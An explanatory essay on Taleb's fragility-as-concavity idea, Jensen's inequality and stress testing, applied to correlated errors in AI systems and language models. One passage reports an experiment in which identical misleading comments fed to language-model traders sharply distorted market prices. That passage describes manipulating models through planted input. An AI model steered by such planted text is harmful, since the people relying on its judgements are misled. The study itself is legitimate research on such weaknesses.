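# Fragility as Concavity: Taleb's Idea and Disproportionate Harm from AI

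## What Taleb means by fragility

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader and a professor of risk engineering at New York University, calls a thing fragile if it loses from variation, that is, from swings and shocks in whatever acts on it. He built his book *Antifragile* (2012) on the claim that everything gains or loses from variation. A wine glass does best when nobody touches it. A rock comes out about the same however roughly people handle it, and Taleb calls such things robust. The Hydra of Greek myth grew more heads when a hero attacked it, so it gained from harm. Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, a short essay, had already coined the word "antifragile" for that case, with the picture of a parcel stamped "please mishandle". Most people, he noted, offer "robust" or "unbreakable" as the opposite of fragile, and those words only name the midpoint. (The claim about "everything" is therefore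 a little strong even by Taleb's lights, since the rock neither gains nor loses.)

The idea is appealing in practice because, according to Taleb, it is far easier to tell whether something is fragile than to predict the event that will break it. Anyone can see that a china shop will do badly in an earthquake without knowing when the next earthquake will come. A few writers have since applied the idea, or something close to it, to the mistakes of AI systems and to AI policy. Whether it fits there depends on Taleb's exact claim, which is about the shape of a curve.

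### The response curve

A stressor is a variable that acts on a system, such as the height of a fall, the dose of a drug, or the number of errors in a week. The response curve gives the system's outcome at each level of the stressor. Harm counts here as a negative outcome, so the curve for a person falling starts at zero and goes down as the height increases.

If the curve bends downward, each further unit of stress does more harm than the last. Fragile things, in Taleb's sense, have this kind of curve, which is called concave. Antifragile things have convex curves, which bend upward, and robust things have curves that are close to flat. If the curve is a sloping straight line, stress does harm, possibly a lot, but the harm depends only on the total stress, not on how unevenly it arrives.

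Scott Alexander illustrates the convex case with a financial option in a 2021 review of the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone pays $1 for the right to buy oil next year at today's price of $10. If oil can move by 20% either way, the buyer ends up $1 ahead or $1 behind, and breaks even on average. If oil can move by $100 either way, the buyer still loses at most $1 but may make $99. Wider swings raise the buyer's average result, and the buyer doesn't have to predict their direction.

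Many writers count harm as positive rather than negative, which causes confusion because it flips the curve. Taleb often uses the example of road traffic, where extra cars barely slow a half-empty motorway, but near capacity, on his rough numbers, 10% more cars can add 50% to the journey. The curve bends upward if it shows journey time in minutes and downward if it shows the driver's loss as a negative number. In a footnote to *Working With Convex Responses*, a paper on drug dosing in cancer, Taleb and West (2022) warn that harm appears convex when counted as positive and concave when counted as negative. *Antifragile perimeter control* (2024), a traffic-engineering paper, attributes to Taleb the view that antifragility is a concave response, which makes sense only if the response is a cost. Under either convention, the safe check for fragility is whether the next unit of stress does more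 harm than the last.

Curvature also depends on the stressor and its size. Taleb's 2011 essay gives the example of an investment portfolio that is slightly concave to a small fall in the market but not to a very large one.

### Jensen's inequality

The link between the bend and the harm from variation is a theorem that the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For a concave response curve f and a stressor X that varies at random,

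E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]),

where E means the average. In words, the average outcome is no better than the outcome at the average stress. For a convex curve the inequality turns round.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) observe in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that a fall from 10 metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from 1 metre. Suppose, for convenience, that the outcome of a fall is minus the square of its height in metres: f(h) = −h². One fall of 10 metres then has an outcome of −100, while ten falls of 1 metre have outcomes of −1 each, or −10 in total. The ten short falls cover the same total distance but do a tenth of the harm.

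If a coin toss decides between no fall and a fall of 10 metres, the average height is 5 metres and the average harm is 50. A guaranteed fall of 5 metres causes harm of 25, so the variation adds the other 25. If the coin decides between 4 metres and 6 metres, the average height is still 5 metres, but the average harm is only 26, so the variation adds just 1. With this curve, the extra harm always equals the variance of the height (the average squared distance from the mean), so doubling the spread quadruples the extra harm.

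Taleb's 2011 essay makes the same point with the example of a grandmother. She is fine after two hours at 70°F, but in serious trouble after one hour at 0°F and another at 140°F, though the average is 70°F both times. The essay's verbal statement of Jensen's inequality is garbled, but its formula and its numerical example with a die are correct.

### The survival argument

So far this is only a definition and a theorem that variation hurts when a curve is concave. Taleb goes further and argues that anything breakable that still exists must respond this way. He gives the argument in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), written with the mathematician Raphael Douady, which also contains their formal definition of fragility. Small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, the small shocks would add up and quickly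 destroy the object. Since the object still exists, small shocks must do less than their proportional share of harm, and large shocks more.

Their standard example is a coffee cup. Nearly 8,000 earthquakes below magnitude 2 occur around the world each day and nobody notices them, while one of magnitude 6 makes the news. Each step on the Richter scale means ten times as much ground motion. If damage to a cup were proportional to shaking, ten thousand tremors of magnitude 2 would do as much damage as one of magnitude 6 at the same distance, and at 8,000 a day that many would occur in about thirty hours. No single cup is exposed to all the world's tremors, but a cup does survive years of footsteps, slammed doors and washing-up.

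The same arithmetic applies to the human body. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of the book, Taleb (2012) puts the limit of a survivable fall at around thirty feet, or roughly 9,100 millimetres. If harm were proportional to height, about 9,100 bumps of one millimetre would kill a person, and people experience about that many in an ordinary day on their feet. The chapter takes its title from a rabbinical story about a king who swore in anger to crush his son with a great stone. His adviser had the stone broken into pebbles and thrown one at a time, so the king kept his oath and the son survived.

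The argument is a good one, but it shows less than Taleb sometimes takes from it.

Variation harms a fragile thing only up to the breaking point, the level of stress that destroys it. Taleb and Douady state this limit themselves, and Taleb and West add that harm stops increasing once a thing is totally broken. Suppose a fall of 10 metres is fatal, which we count as a harm of 100, and a fall of 20 metres does the same harm. A coin toss between no fall and a fall of 20 metres then does an average harm of 50, while a certain fall of 10 metres does 100, so variation helps when the average fall is already fatal. Alexander gives a medical example, in which an experimental drug is a reasonable gamble for a dying patient, who has little left to lose, but a poor one for a healthy person.

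Survival also implies something slightly weaker than concavity, namely that one shock of size nx does more harm than n shocks of size x. Any concave curve that starts at zero has this property, but so do some curves that are not concave throughout. For example, the harm from a fall might grow as the square of the height up to 1 metre, and by 1.5 for every metre after that. One fall of 10 metres then does 14.5 units of harm, while ten falls of 1 metre do only 10 in total. But the curve is a straight line above 1 metre, so a coin toss between falls of 1 metre and 9 metres does 7 units of harm on average, the same as a certain fall of 5 metres. An object with this curve could pass Taleb's survival test and still lose nothing from variation over most of its range.

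Taleb and colleagues also tie fragility to the ability to withstand small impacts and recover from them. Unlike a cup, a body can repair itself, so a person who survives a thousand bruises may have a concave response or may simply have had time to heal between them. The survival record is the same in both cases, and the two can be told apart only when the small shocks come all at once.

The argument's most important limit for anything new is that it depends on a long record. It works for cups, skeletons and species because they have already been exposed to enormous numbers of small shocks. A technology a few years old has no such record. Its small harms might be adding up in proportion, but too recently for anyone to see the total, or its curve might bend steeply just beyond the stress it has met so far. An old institution facing a new stressor is in a similar position. A bank's record of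 surviving a century of clerks' errors may not carry over to errors of another kind. Taleb and colleagues argue that nature's long history leaves less uncertainty about its ways, so doubt about the models should mean more precaution with new techniques. That may be sound advice, particularly where the worst case is ruin, a loss with no recovery, but it gives no information about the curve's shape.

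### How this differs from risk aversion

Economists have long used concave curves for a different purpose, to model risk aversion. A risk-averse person would take a sure $50 over a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. In the usual model, that person's utility curve is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. Jensen's inequality then explains why the coin toss is worth less to them than its average payout.

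The same mathematics of concavity applies to utility curves, which describe what a person prefers, and to response curves, which describe what happens to an object. Taleb and Douady insist on the distinction, and complain that the economists' approach ends in the circular claim that "risk is what risk-averters hate". A coffee cup, a house or a bridge can break even though it has no preferences. Enjoying danger does not make a person's response curve any straighter either, since loving heights does not strengthen a stuntman's bones.

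Choosing a scale for the harm still requires judgement. The coin toss over a 10-metre fall did more harm on average than the certain 5-metre fall because the falls scored 100 and 25. If the same injuries were scored by the square roots of those numbers, the curve would become a straight line and variation would no longer add to the average harm. Damage to a cup can be measured by the price of a new one, but for injuries, or for damage to a society, someone has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another before anyone can tell whether the harm is curved.

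### Do the examples have anything in common?

The book applies these ideas to options, evolution, exercise, city-states, small restaurants and the Mafia. In his review, Alexander asks whether the first three really have anything in common, or whether each is antifragile for its own reasons, in which case the category explains nothing. The psychologist Michael Shermer raised a related worry when the book came out, in *Creative Resilience*, his review for *Nature*. Shermer (2012) pointed out that hindsight makes it easy to cite mammoths and the Blockbuster video chain as proof that size is dangerous, while Apple and Google were flourishing.

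Taleb's 2013 letter to *Nature*, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, answers Shermer and is also the best reply to Alexander, whose review appeared eight years later. In it, Taleb says that the relation between fragility, curvature and sensitivity to disorder is mathematical and does not come from empirical data. Members of the category need to share only the shape of their response, much as bacteria and unpaid debts can both grow exponentially.

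This justifies the concept but not the examples, because the theorem only covers what follows if a curve is concave. Whether large companies really have concave curves is an empirical question, and Shermer's warning still applies to it.

Taleb's account of antifragility has more serious problems than his account of fragility. Eric Falkenstein, a finance writer, argues in Falkenblog's *Antifragility is just Hormesis (to the extent it works)* (2019) that the popular examples are cases of hormesis, in which a small dose of a stressor strengthens an organism, and that hormesis is not convexity. He seems to be right, because in his example a glass of wine a day does good and a great deal of wine ruins the liver, and a smooth curve that rises and then falls has to bend downward around its peak. He adds that evolution benefits the group while many of the individuals die. *Beyond Resilience* (2026),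 a paper on the security of industrial control systems, is more sympathetic to the idea of antifragility but makes a similar argument. It argues that a system with a convex response is antifragile only if it also adapts after a shock and then performs better when tested again.

None of this applies to the cup, because its fragility doesn't involve growing stronger or adapting. In an earlier review, Falkenblog's *taleb mishandles fragility* (2012), Falkenstein raises another objection that does apply to fragile things. He argues that curvature alone does not determine whether an exposure is good or bad, because protection against variation has a price and people often overpay for it. His example is being nice to strangers, which is a concave bet because a stranger occasionally takes advantage, but is still a good way to behave.

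## How Taleb and Douady define and test for fragility

Taleb and Douady formally define fragility by how much worse a thing's worst outcomes become, on average, when conditions get more variable. They propose using concavity to detect fragility, but write that they do not use it "as a definition of fragility". In his letter to *Nature*, however, Taleb defines fragility as an accelerating sensitivity to a harmful stressor, which plots as a concave curve. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (2024) also includes the curve in its definition. It defines a system that earns a reward as antifragile if its reward curve is convex, and gives worst outcomes no special role.

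The two versions usually agree, and much of the paper's mathematics is about when they do. Taleb and Douady published the paper in *Quantitative Finance* in 2013, after circulating a draft the year before.

### The definition

Take a firm whose yearly result, X, averages zero and follows the bell-shaped normal (or Gaussian) distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 million dollars. The definition uses these quantities:

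- The centre, Ω, is a fixed reference value. For the firm it is zero.
- The deviation below the centre is s = E[max(Ω − X, 0)]. Results above the centre count as zero. For the firm, s is 3.99 million.
- The threshold, K, is an outcome bad enough to matter, such as the loss that would close the firm. Suppose that is a loss of 20 million.
- The shortfall, ξ, is the average distance below the centre when only outcomes below K count: ξ = E[(Ω − X) · 1(X < K)], where 1(X < K) equals 1 if the result is below K and 0 otherwise. For the firm, ξ is 0.54 million.

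Fragility is the derivative of the shortfall with respect to the deviation:

V = ∂ξ/∂s

Suppose the firm's standard deviation rises from 10 million to 11 million. The deviation s rises by a tenth, to 4.39 million, but the shortfall rises by more than half, to 0.84 million. At the original standard deviation, V is 0.68, so each extra dollar of ordinary deviation adds about 68 cents to the expected loss from disasters. Taleb and Douady call V the tail vega, after the options trader's word for a price's sensitivity to volatility.

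Taleb and Douady avoid the standard deviation because it can be infinite when extreme events are common enough, while the average deviation is often still finite. They don't use the probability of falling below K because it leaves out the consequences, since two firms can be equally likely to fail and lose very different amounts when they do. In finance, "expected shortfall" usually means the average loss in only the cases that fall below the threshold. The paper's version averages over all cases, counting those above K as zero, so a disaster that hardly ever happens adds little to it. The deviation s also grows if the whole distribution shifts downward without getting wider, so the definition covers a larger average dose of stress as well as a more variable one.

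Robustness then means that V stays below a limit at K and at every threshold below it. Antifragility requires both that tail sensitivity on the bad side stay below a limit and that gains on the good side grow at least in proportion to the spread there. In the paper, antifragility is not the simple opposite of fragility, though Taleb's letter calls it "the opposite", and no single number can measure it.

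### From the stressor to the outcome

Nobody knows the probabilities of what will happen to a particular coffee cup. It is easier to determine how the cup responds to a stressor, such as shaking, and how variable the shaking is. Taleb and Douady call the resulting fragility inherited. If the outcome is Y = f(X), where f is the response curve and X the stressor, inherited fragility is how much Y's shortfall grows for each unit increase in X's deviation. They measure X so that lower values are worse.

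Their first theorem, the fragility transfer theorem, compares the outcome with the stressor. Suppose that f is smooth, that it rises everywhere below the centre, and that f(Ω) = Ω. Then Y is more fragile at the threshold f(K) than X is at K if and only if

∫ w(x) f″(x) dx < 0, over all x below Ω.

Here f″ is the second derivative of the response curve, which is negative where the curve is concave, and w is a weight that depends on K and on the distribution of the stressor. To calculate it, let P(x) be the average amount by which X falls below x, and let P_K(x) be the same average when only cases with X below K count. Then

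w(x) = P_K′(x)/P_K′(Ω) − P′(x)/P′(Ω),

where the prime means the rate of change as the spread grows. Concavity adds to fragility where w is positive and subtracts from it where w is negative.

The second, the fragility exacerbation theorem, shows where the weight is positive. There is a level Θ below the centre such that, for every threshold K ≤ Θ, the weight is positive for all x up to some point κ between K and the centre. If the response curve is concave below κ and straight from there to the centre, the outcome is more fragile than the stressor. For a normal distribution, Θ lies 1.585 standard deviations below the centre. This follows from the definition, because for a threshold k standard deviations below the centre, V = (1 + k²)e^(−k²/2), which falls back to 1, its value at the centre, when k = 1.585.

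So curvature in the bad tail raises fragility, but curvature near the centre can lower it. This is easier to believe with numbers. Let the stressor be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and put K at −2, where V is 0.68. Suppose the outcome equals the stressor down to −1.5, and beyond that each unit of stress costs two units. The outcome's V is then 0.72, so it is more fragile than the stressor. Now let the double cost begin at −0.5 instead. Every stress below that point now does more harm than before, yet V drops to 0.65. (The theorem needs smooth curves, so imagine the corners slightly rounded.)

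This happens because the theorem measures each variable against its own deviation. A bend near the centre worsens ordinary bad outcomes as well as disasters, and the theorem measures the disasters against the ordinary bad outcomes. Inherited fragility uses the stressor's deviation instead and gives the order most people would expect, 0.95 for the first curve and 1.22 for the second. Taleb and Douady summarise their result as an equivalence between inherited fragility and concavity on the bad side, but they prove it only for relative fragility, and the result depends on where the bend is.

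### The three-point test

In practice few people know f″ or w. The paper's test needs only three values of the response: one at a central level of the stressor, and two at equal distances above and below it. The tester averages the outer two and subtracts the middle one:

D = ½[f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] − f(x)

With harm counted as a negative outcome, a negative D means that variation of size Δ makes the average outcome worse.

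In the worked example, a hypothetical government expects unemployment to average 9% over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion in local currency. But unemployment over such periods has moved by one percentage point on average. The deficit would be 75 billion at 8% unemployment and 550 billion at 10%, so a one-point fall shrinks it by 125 billion while a one-point rise adds 350 billion. These two deficits average 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the forecast. Even if the government has the right model and the right average for unemployment, its forecast is too optimistic because it ignores how much unemployment varies.

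Strictly, this shows that the average is biased, not that the tail is sensitive. The same example can show tail sensitivity if we set K at a deficit of 500 billion and measure losses from the central forecast. If unemployment is certain to be 9%, the shortfall below K is zero. If it is equally likely to be 8% or 10%, the shortfall is zero at 8% and 350 billion at 10%, for an average of 175 billion.

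The paper's step-by-step procedure divides the average of the outer values by the middle one, and a ratio above 1 is supposed to reveal fragility. In the budget example, the ratio is −312.5 divided by −200, or 1.56. This works for a deficit because both numbers are negative. If the same government had another 700 billion of revenue at every level of unemployment, the balances would be 625, 500 and 150 billion. The curve would have the same bend and D would still be −112.5 billion, but the ratio would be 0.78, which would wrongly suggest that variation helps. If the middle balance were zero, the ratio would be undefined. The difference, D, is the safer measure, and Taleb uses this form in *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, a technical appendix to *Antifragile*.

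The same appendix applies the idea to probabilities themselves. In a normal distribution, a result more than three standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 observations. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, that probability rises by about 60%; if it is 5% smaller, the probability falls by about 40%. Errors in the estimate therefore make rare events more likely on average than a naive calculation suggests. (The appendix puts the underestimate at about 20%, which is the gap between 60 and 40. Averaging the two changes gives 10%.)

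Taleb and Douady argue that the test works even with a bad model, just as a wrongly marked ruler can show whether a child is growing even though it can't give the child's height. But the ruler's error has to be consistent, because an error that changes along the ruler would distort the comparison too. The paper therefore lists conditions on how the true distribution may differ from the assumed one. If a model treats losses as a straight line, the test will find no fragility, however curved the real losses are.

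### Banks and public debt

The main application is to bank stress tests, in which supervisors ask how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) point out in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that these tests usually try one or two scenarios and report a pass or a fail. The results don't show what a slightly worse recession would do.

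Two effects make curvature likely here. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered a rogue trader's positions and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. A sale that large lowers the price the seller gets, and the paper argues that ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have lost far less. Lower prices can also force banks to sell more, which lowers prices further.

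Taleb and colleagues tested 12 large American banks against a scenario of almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which they judged about 4% likely based on past experience. The outcome was each bank's Tier 1 ratio, its core capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. They then made conditions better and worse by one or two mean deviations. Bank 1 ended the central scenario with a ratio of 1.639%. Its ratio was 0.373% with growth one deviation worse and 2.835% with growth one deviation better. The average of these two ratios is 1.604%, so D is −0.035 percentage points, a very slight bend.

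Larger shocks, applied to several variables at once, produced larger bends. These are the results for four of the banks when credit growth, credit losses and income moved together by two mean deviations. The figures are percentage points of the Tier 1 ratio, and rank 1 is the worst.

| Bank | Change in the central scenario | Further change, worse conditions | Further change, better conditions | D | Rank by stress test | Rank by D |
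|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −8.48 | −19.50 | +6.23 | −6.64 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | −2.82 | −10.92 | +4.19 | −3.36 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | −15.07 | −3.09 | +1.72 | −0.69 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | +2.27 | −2.02 | +2.00 | −0.01 | 12 | 12 |

Bank 4 looks fairly safe in the ordinary stress test, but it would lose nearly 11 more points of capital in a somewhat worse recession. Bank 6 has terrible losses in the central scenario but little extra sensitivity around it. A supervisor who looked only at D would pass Bank 6, so the test can't replace the ordinary one, and Taleb and colleagues present it as an addition.

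They also overstate the agreement between the rankings when they describe them as broadly consistent, with several exceptions. The rank correlation between the stress test and D is about 0.25 when only growth varies and 0.15 when the three drivers vary together, where 1 would be full agreement and 0 none. The new ranking therefore contains either a lot of information that the old one lacks or a lot of noise.

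Some of the curvature comes from the modelling assumptions. The stress test assumes, based on cited empirical evidence, that a bank's funding costs rise faster as its capital falls, and it includes a feedback loop between weak banks and weak growth. In a footnote, Taleb and colleagues accept that a bend may be real or may show that the model needs work. This problem is worse in their second case study, on the public debt of seven unnamed countries. For every country, a fall in growth added more to debt than an equal rise removed. In the most exposed country, growth two deviations lower added 80.1% of GDP to net debt, while growth two deviations higher removed only 63.1%. But the formula for the debt ratio divides by growth each year, and dividing by a varying number automatically produces this kind of curve. The finding that all seven countries are fragile therefore follows mostly from the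 arithmetic, though the sizes of the effects are still informative.

### Does it beat other measures of risk?

In their 2012 draft, Taleb and Douady assert that the test "outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk" and describe stress testing as "something that has never worked in history". They cite the case of Dexia, a bank that got into trouble soon after passing a stress test, but offer no systematic comparison. In the abstract of a 2014 version, they claim only that the test "improves on stress testing".

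The IMF working paper shows that the two methods rank banks differently, but not which ranking is right. A fair test would rank banks by both methods before a crisis, then check which ranking better identified the banks that later failed.

The sweeping claim about stress tests is false, at least for the European tests of 2014. In *Back-testing European stress tests*, Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017) used the banks' own projections to estimate how sensitive each bank was to growth, inflation and unemployment, then applied those estimates to what actually happened in the economy. The predicted losses matched the real ones without bias across the sample. The 2011 tests were of lower quality, and banks in countries with weaker banking systems tended to underestimate their losses. Camara and colleagues also had to correct for Jensen's inequality because their loss curve was not straight,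 but the correction was only 6%. These results don't settle the matter for the extreme events Taleb worries about, because the real economy stayed well away from the adverse scenario.

The Bank of England paper *Taking uncertainty seriously* reports simulations in which simple ways of setting banks' capital requirements sometimes did better than complex ones, particularly when data were scarce. This gives some support to simple methods such as the three-point test, but the simulations tested other methods.

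### Where the test goes wrong

Fragility under this definition depends on the threshold K. Taleb and Douady note that one exposure can be more fragile than another at a nearby threshold and much less fragile at a distant one. They also criticize ordinary stress tests for using an arbitrary stress level, but K is arbitrary too unless something physical or legal fixes it, such as the load that breaks a beam or the point at which a bank is insolvent.

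The test can reveal the error caused by treating a variable as fixed, as the government did with unemployment, but it can't find a variable that the model leaves out. The paper gives the example of an option-pricing model that omits credit risk. Varying the interest rate or the volatility in that model will never reveal that the other party might not pay.

A different problem is that D changes sign past the breaking point, because variation there reduces the average harm, as it did for the falls that were already fatal on average. Suppose a stress below 10 does no harm and a stress above 10 does 100 units of harm. A steady stress of 9 does no harm, but a stress that alternates between 7 and 11 does 50 units on average. A steady stress of 11 does 100 units, but a stress that alternates between 9 and 13 does 50 on average.

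The size of the step also matters. Someone who tests this object at 9 with steps of half a unit will find no harm at 8.5, 9 or 9.5 and conclude that it is robust, even though it is destroyed at 10. Taleb and colleagues advise repeating the test with larger and smaller steps, but concede that there is no obvious rule for when to stop.

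## When AI errors do disproportionate harm

An AI system can make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces and still do more harm. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) mentions that this could happen, for example, if many connected systems depend on the AI, because each accident would then be bigger.

Arguments that AI errors do disproportionate harm often merge the claim that errors arrive in clusters with the claim that twenty errors in one week do more harm than twenty spread over several weeks. Taleb's curvature is only about the second claim, which concerns the response curve, or how harm changes with the number of errors in a given period. Clustering makes the number of errors per week more variable, but that adds to the average harm only if the response is curved.

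### An illustration

Suppose an office makes 100 decisions a week. When people make them, each decision independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. An AI gets only 3% wrong, but its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, perhaps because it misreads similar cases in the same way. The harm in a week is the square of the number of errors. Harm is counted as positive here, so the curve bends upward.

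If N is the number of decisions, p the error rate and ρ the average correlation between the errors in any two decisions, the number of errors n has an average of Np and a variance of

Var(n) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Since harm is n², expected harm is the square of the average number of errors plus the variance. For the people that is 25 + 4.75 = 29.75. For the AI it is 9 + 60.5 = 69.5, more than twice as much. The AI does more expected harm only when its errors cluster and the harm is curved. If harm were proportional to errors, the AI would do less, 3 against 5. With independent errors, its expected harm would be only 11.9, even with the squared curve.

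Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the term in square brackets 20.8, so the AI's weekly error rate varies as much as if it made only about five independent decisions a week. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the same factor reduces a panel of nine AI judges to about two independent votes. An AI could fit the office example by making no errors in 87 weeks out of 100 and getting about 22% of decisions wrong in the other 13. A manager who watched this AI for two months would have nearly a one in three chance of seeing no errors.

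The comparison is sensitive to how correlated we assume the people's errors are. If the correlation were 0.1, say because they all follow the same flawed manual, their expected harm would be 76.8 and the AI would be the safer choice again. The expected harms are equal at a correlation of about 0.085.

The result also depends on how harm grows with the number of errors. Suppose a single error ruins the whole week's work and further errors add nothing. With the pattern above, the AI ruins about 13 weeks in 100, while the people ruin more than 99. Clustering helps here for the same reason that variation helps past the breaking point. But if the office can cope with 14 errors in a week and collapses at 15, the people reach that point about once in 7,400 weeks and the AI about once in eight.

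Researchers have studied the clustering of AI errors much more than the curve.

### Hatmi's simulated organisation

*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a statistics student's essay for a risk-management prize, applies the same variance formula to a whole organisation. It simulates 200 employees who use AI without any rules about how. Compared with the same organisation without AI, average errors fall by 38%, but the 99th-percentile quarterly loss, which only one quarter in a hundred exceeds, rises by 56%.

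AI hiring tools raise the error correlation by selecting people who think alike, and employees then raise it further by deferring to the AI even when it is wrong. As evidence of this deference, Hatmi cites an experiment with 1,372 participants, in which 79.8% followed the AI's recommendations even when it erred.

In 92% of the simulated quarters, conditions are normal and the AI is competent at most tasks. In the other 8%, a crisis hits the organisation and the AI's range of competence shrinks at the same time. Hatmi based the 8% on the rate of catastrophic failures in IT projects, and the model of correlated errors on the one bank regulators use for loan defaults. Losses are below 600 in normal quarters and above 1,100 in crises. The average loss is 500 and the 99th percentile is 1,714.

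The result depends heavily on these assumptions. With crises in 8% of quarters, the worst 1% of quarters are practically all crises, so the headline figure mostly reflects how badly the model assumes the AI performs in a crisis. If crises came once in 200 quarters, the 99th percentile would probably not reflect them at all. The IT figures also can't show whether an AI's weak spells coincide with an organisation's crises. Hatmi calls the simulation "a stress test, not a forecast", which seems right. Two versions of the code gave results within 2% of each other, which checks the programming but not the assumptions.

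The essay doesn't use Taleb's idea. None of its 45 references is to him, and in its variance formula every error counts as one unit of loss. The larger tail therefore comes from the distribution of errors, not from curvature in the harm.

We can make a rough estimate of average harm by supposing that harm grows as the square of the loss. If average losses fell by 38% to 500, they were about 806 without AI. Average harm is then at least 650,000 without AI (the square of 806), while Hatmi's figures imply something like 300,000 to 450,000 with it. So even with a steeply curved response, the organisation would suffer less harm on average after adopting AI. But if losing 1,500 in one quarter would force it to close, AI makes closure more likely, because a loss that large occurs less than once in a hundred quarters without AI and more often than that with it.

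Hatmi also gives a 94% rise in "risk-adjusted" worst-case losses, which seems to be the 56% rise scaled up by an assumed 25% increase in the amount of work done. Requiring employees to record their own judgement before they consult the AI cuts the 94% rise to 39%, but it also cuts the increase in work from 25% to 10%. Spreading the work across several AI providers reduces the added tail risk by only about 15%.

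### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several providers helps only if their models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Hatmi's statement that leading models already share 60% of their errors is a loose reading of this study, because the 60% covers only questions both models got wrong.

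Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports newer measurements on 67 models from 21 providers. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers can get those right. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions when they were multiple choice, but when Chen removed the options, there were ten that every model got wrong.

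Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If the number of wrong models is always odd, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If it is always even, they are never all wrong together. This difference matters a great deal if harm jumps once errors reach a certain number, but not if harm grows as the square of the number of errors, because the variance depends only on pairs.

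None of these correlations can be used as ρ in the formula for the 100 decisions, because they compare different models on the same question, while ρ compares one AI's decisions on different cases. A high correlation between models means that a second provider adds little protection, but it doesn't mean that either provider's errors come in clusters.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the similarity comes from the models themselves. Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail together on hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that the excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and in some cases reversed, once they accounted for the difficulty of each question. But they also found that this correction can hide real similarity, because if all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the questions they miss as a result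 look hard.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a different correction on 38 models. They compared each pair's shared wrong answers with what the pair's error rates and the other models' choices on the same questions would predict. The remaining excess agreement, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), averaged about 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for those with the least similar. They measured similarity by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both models' writing.

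If all of a bank's models fail on the same case, the harm to the bank is much the same whether the case was hard or the models were alike. The cause matters when we compare the models with people, who may fail on the same hard cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so people's errors are also correlated, though less strongly.

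The 0.77 correlation is probably inflated, though. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 40% and 60% would have an error correlation of about 0.99 if half the events happened. Unless the human figures of 0.1–0.3 were calculated the same way, comparing them with 0.77 isn't very informative.

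Similar behaviour among models can also be useful. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. The price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of language models rose. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Hatmi assumes this pattern of good results in normal times and very bad ones when everyone is wrong together, although here the researchers caused the shared mistake.

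### The CAFE study

De la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez (2026), from the AI lab of the bank Santander, come closer to Taleb's mathematics in *When Stress Becomes Signal*. They cite Taleb and Douady and base their measure on Jensen's inequality. They call their method CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation).

They wrote 50 prompts asking for a risk assessment of a bank, then made ten stressed versions of each by adding varying amounts of contradiction, excess detail, ambiguous references and outdated figures. Five set-ups answered the 500 stressed prompts: a single language model, a team of specialists under a coordinator, a debate, a debate with a supervisor that could demand a stricter answer, and a group of independent analysts whose answers were combined by another model. An automatic judge gave each answer four scores between 0 and 1.

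Stress made every set-up worse. Average quality fell by 31.8% for the single model and by 35.4% for the independent analysts, with the other three in between. Yet all five had positive "Jensen gaps", from 0.078 to 0.098, which de la Chica and colleagues call "antifragility-compatible". They calculated the gap in three steps:

1. They fitted a formula that predicts an answer's four scores from the amount of each stressor in the prompt.
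2. They ran the formula backwards. For each answer, they looked for the amounts of stress that would best explain its scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the amounts they had actually used.
3. They measured how widely these reconstructed amounts varied, and subtracted the variation in the real amounts. For the single model, this was 0.265 − 0.186 = 0.079.

The spread in the third step is the average of the squared stress minus the square of the average stress, so Jensen's inequality applies to it. But the calculation uses stress, not the quality of the answers, and they state that the result is "not a Jensen Gap over task quality". A system that is fragile in Taleb's sense could therefore still have a positive gap. The independent analysts had both the largest gap and the largest drop in quality.

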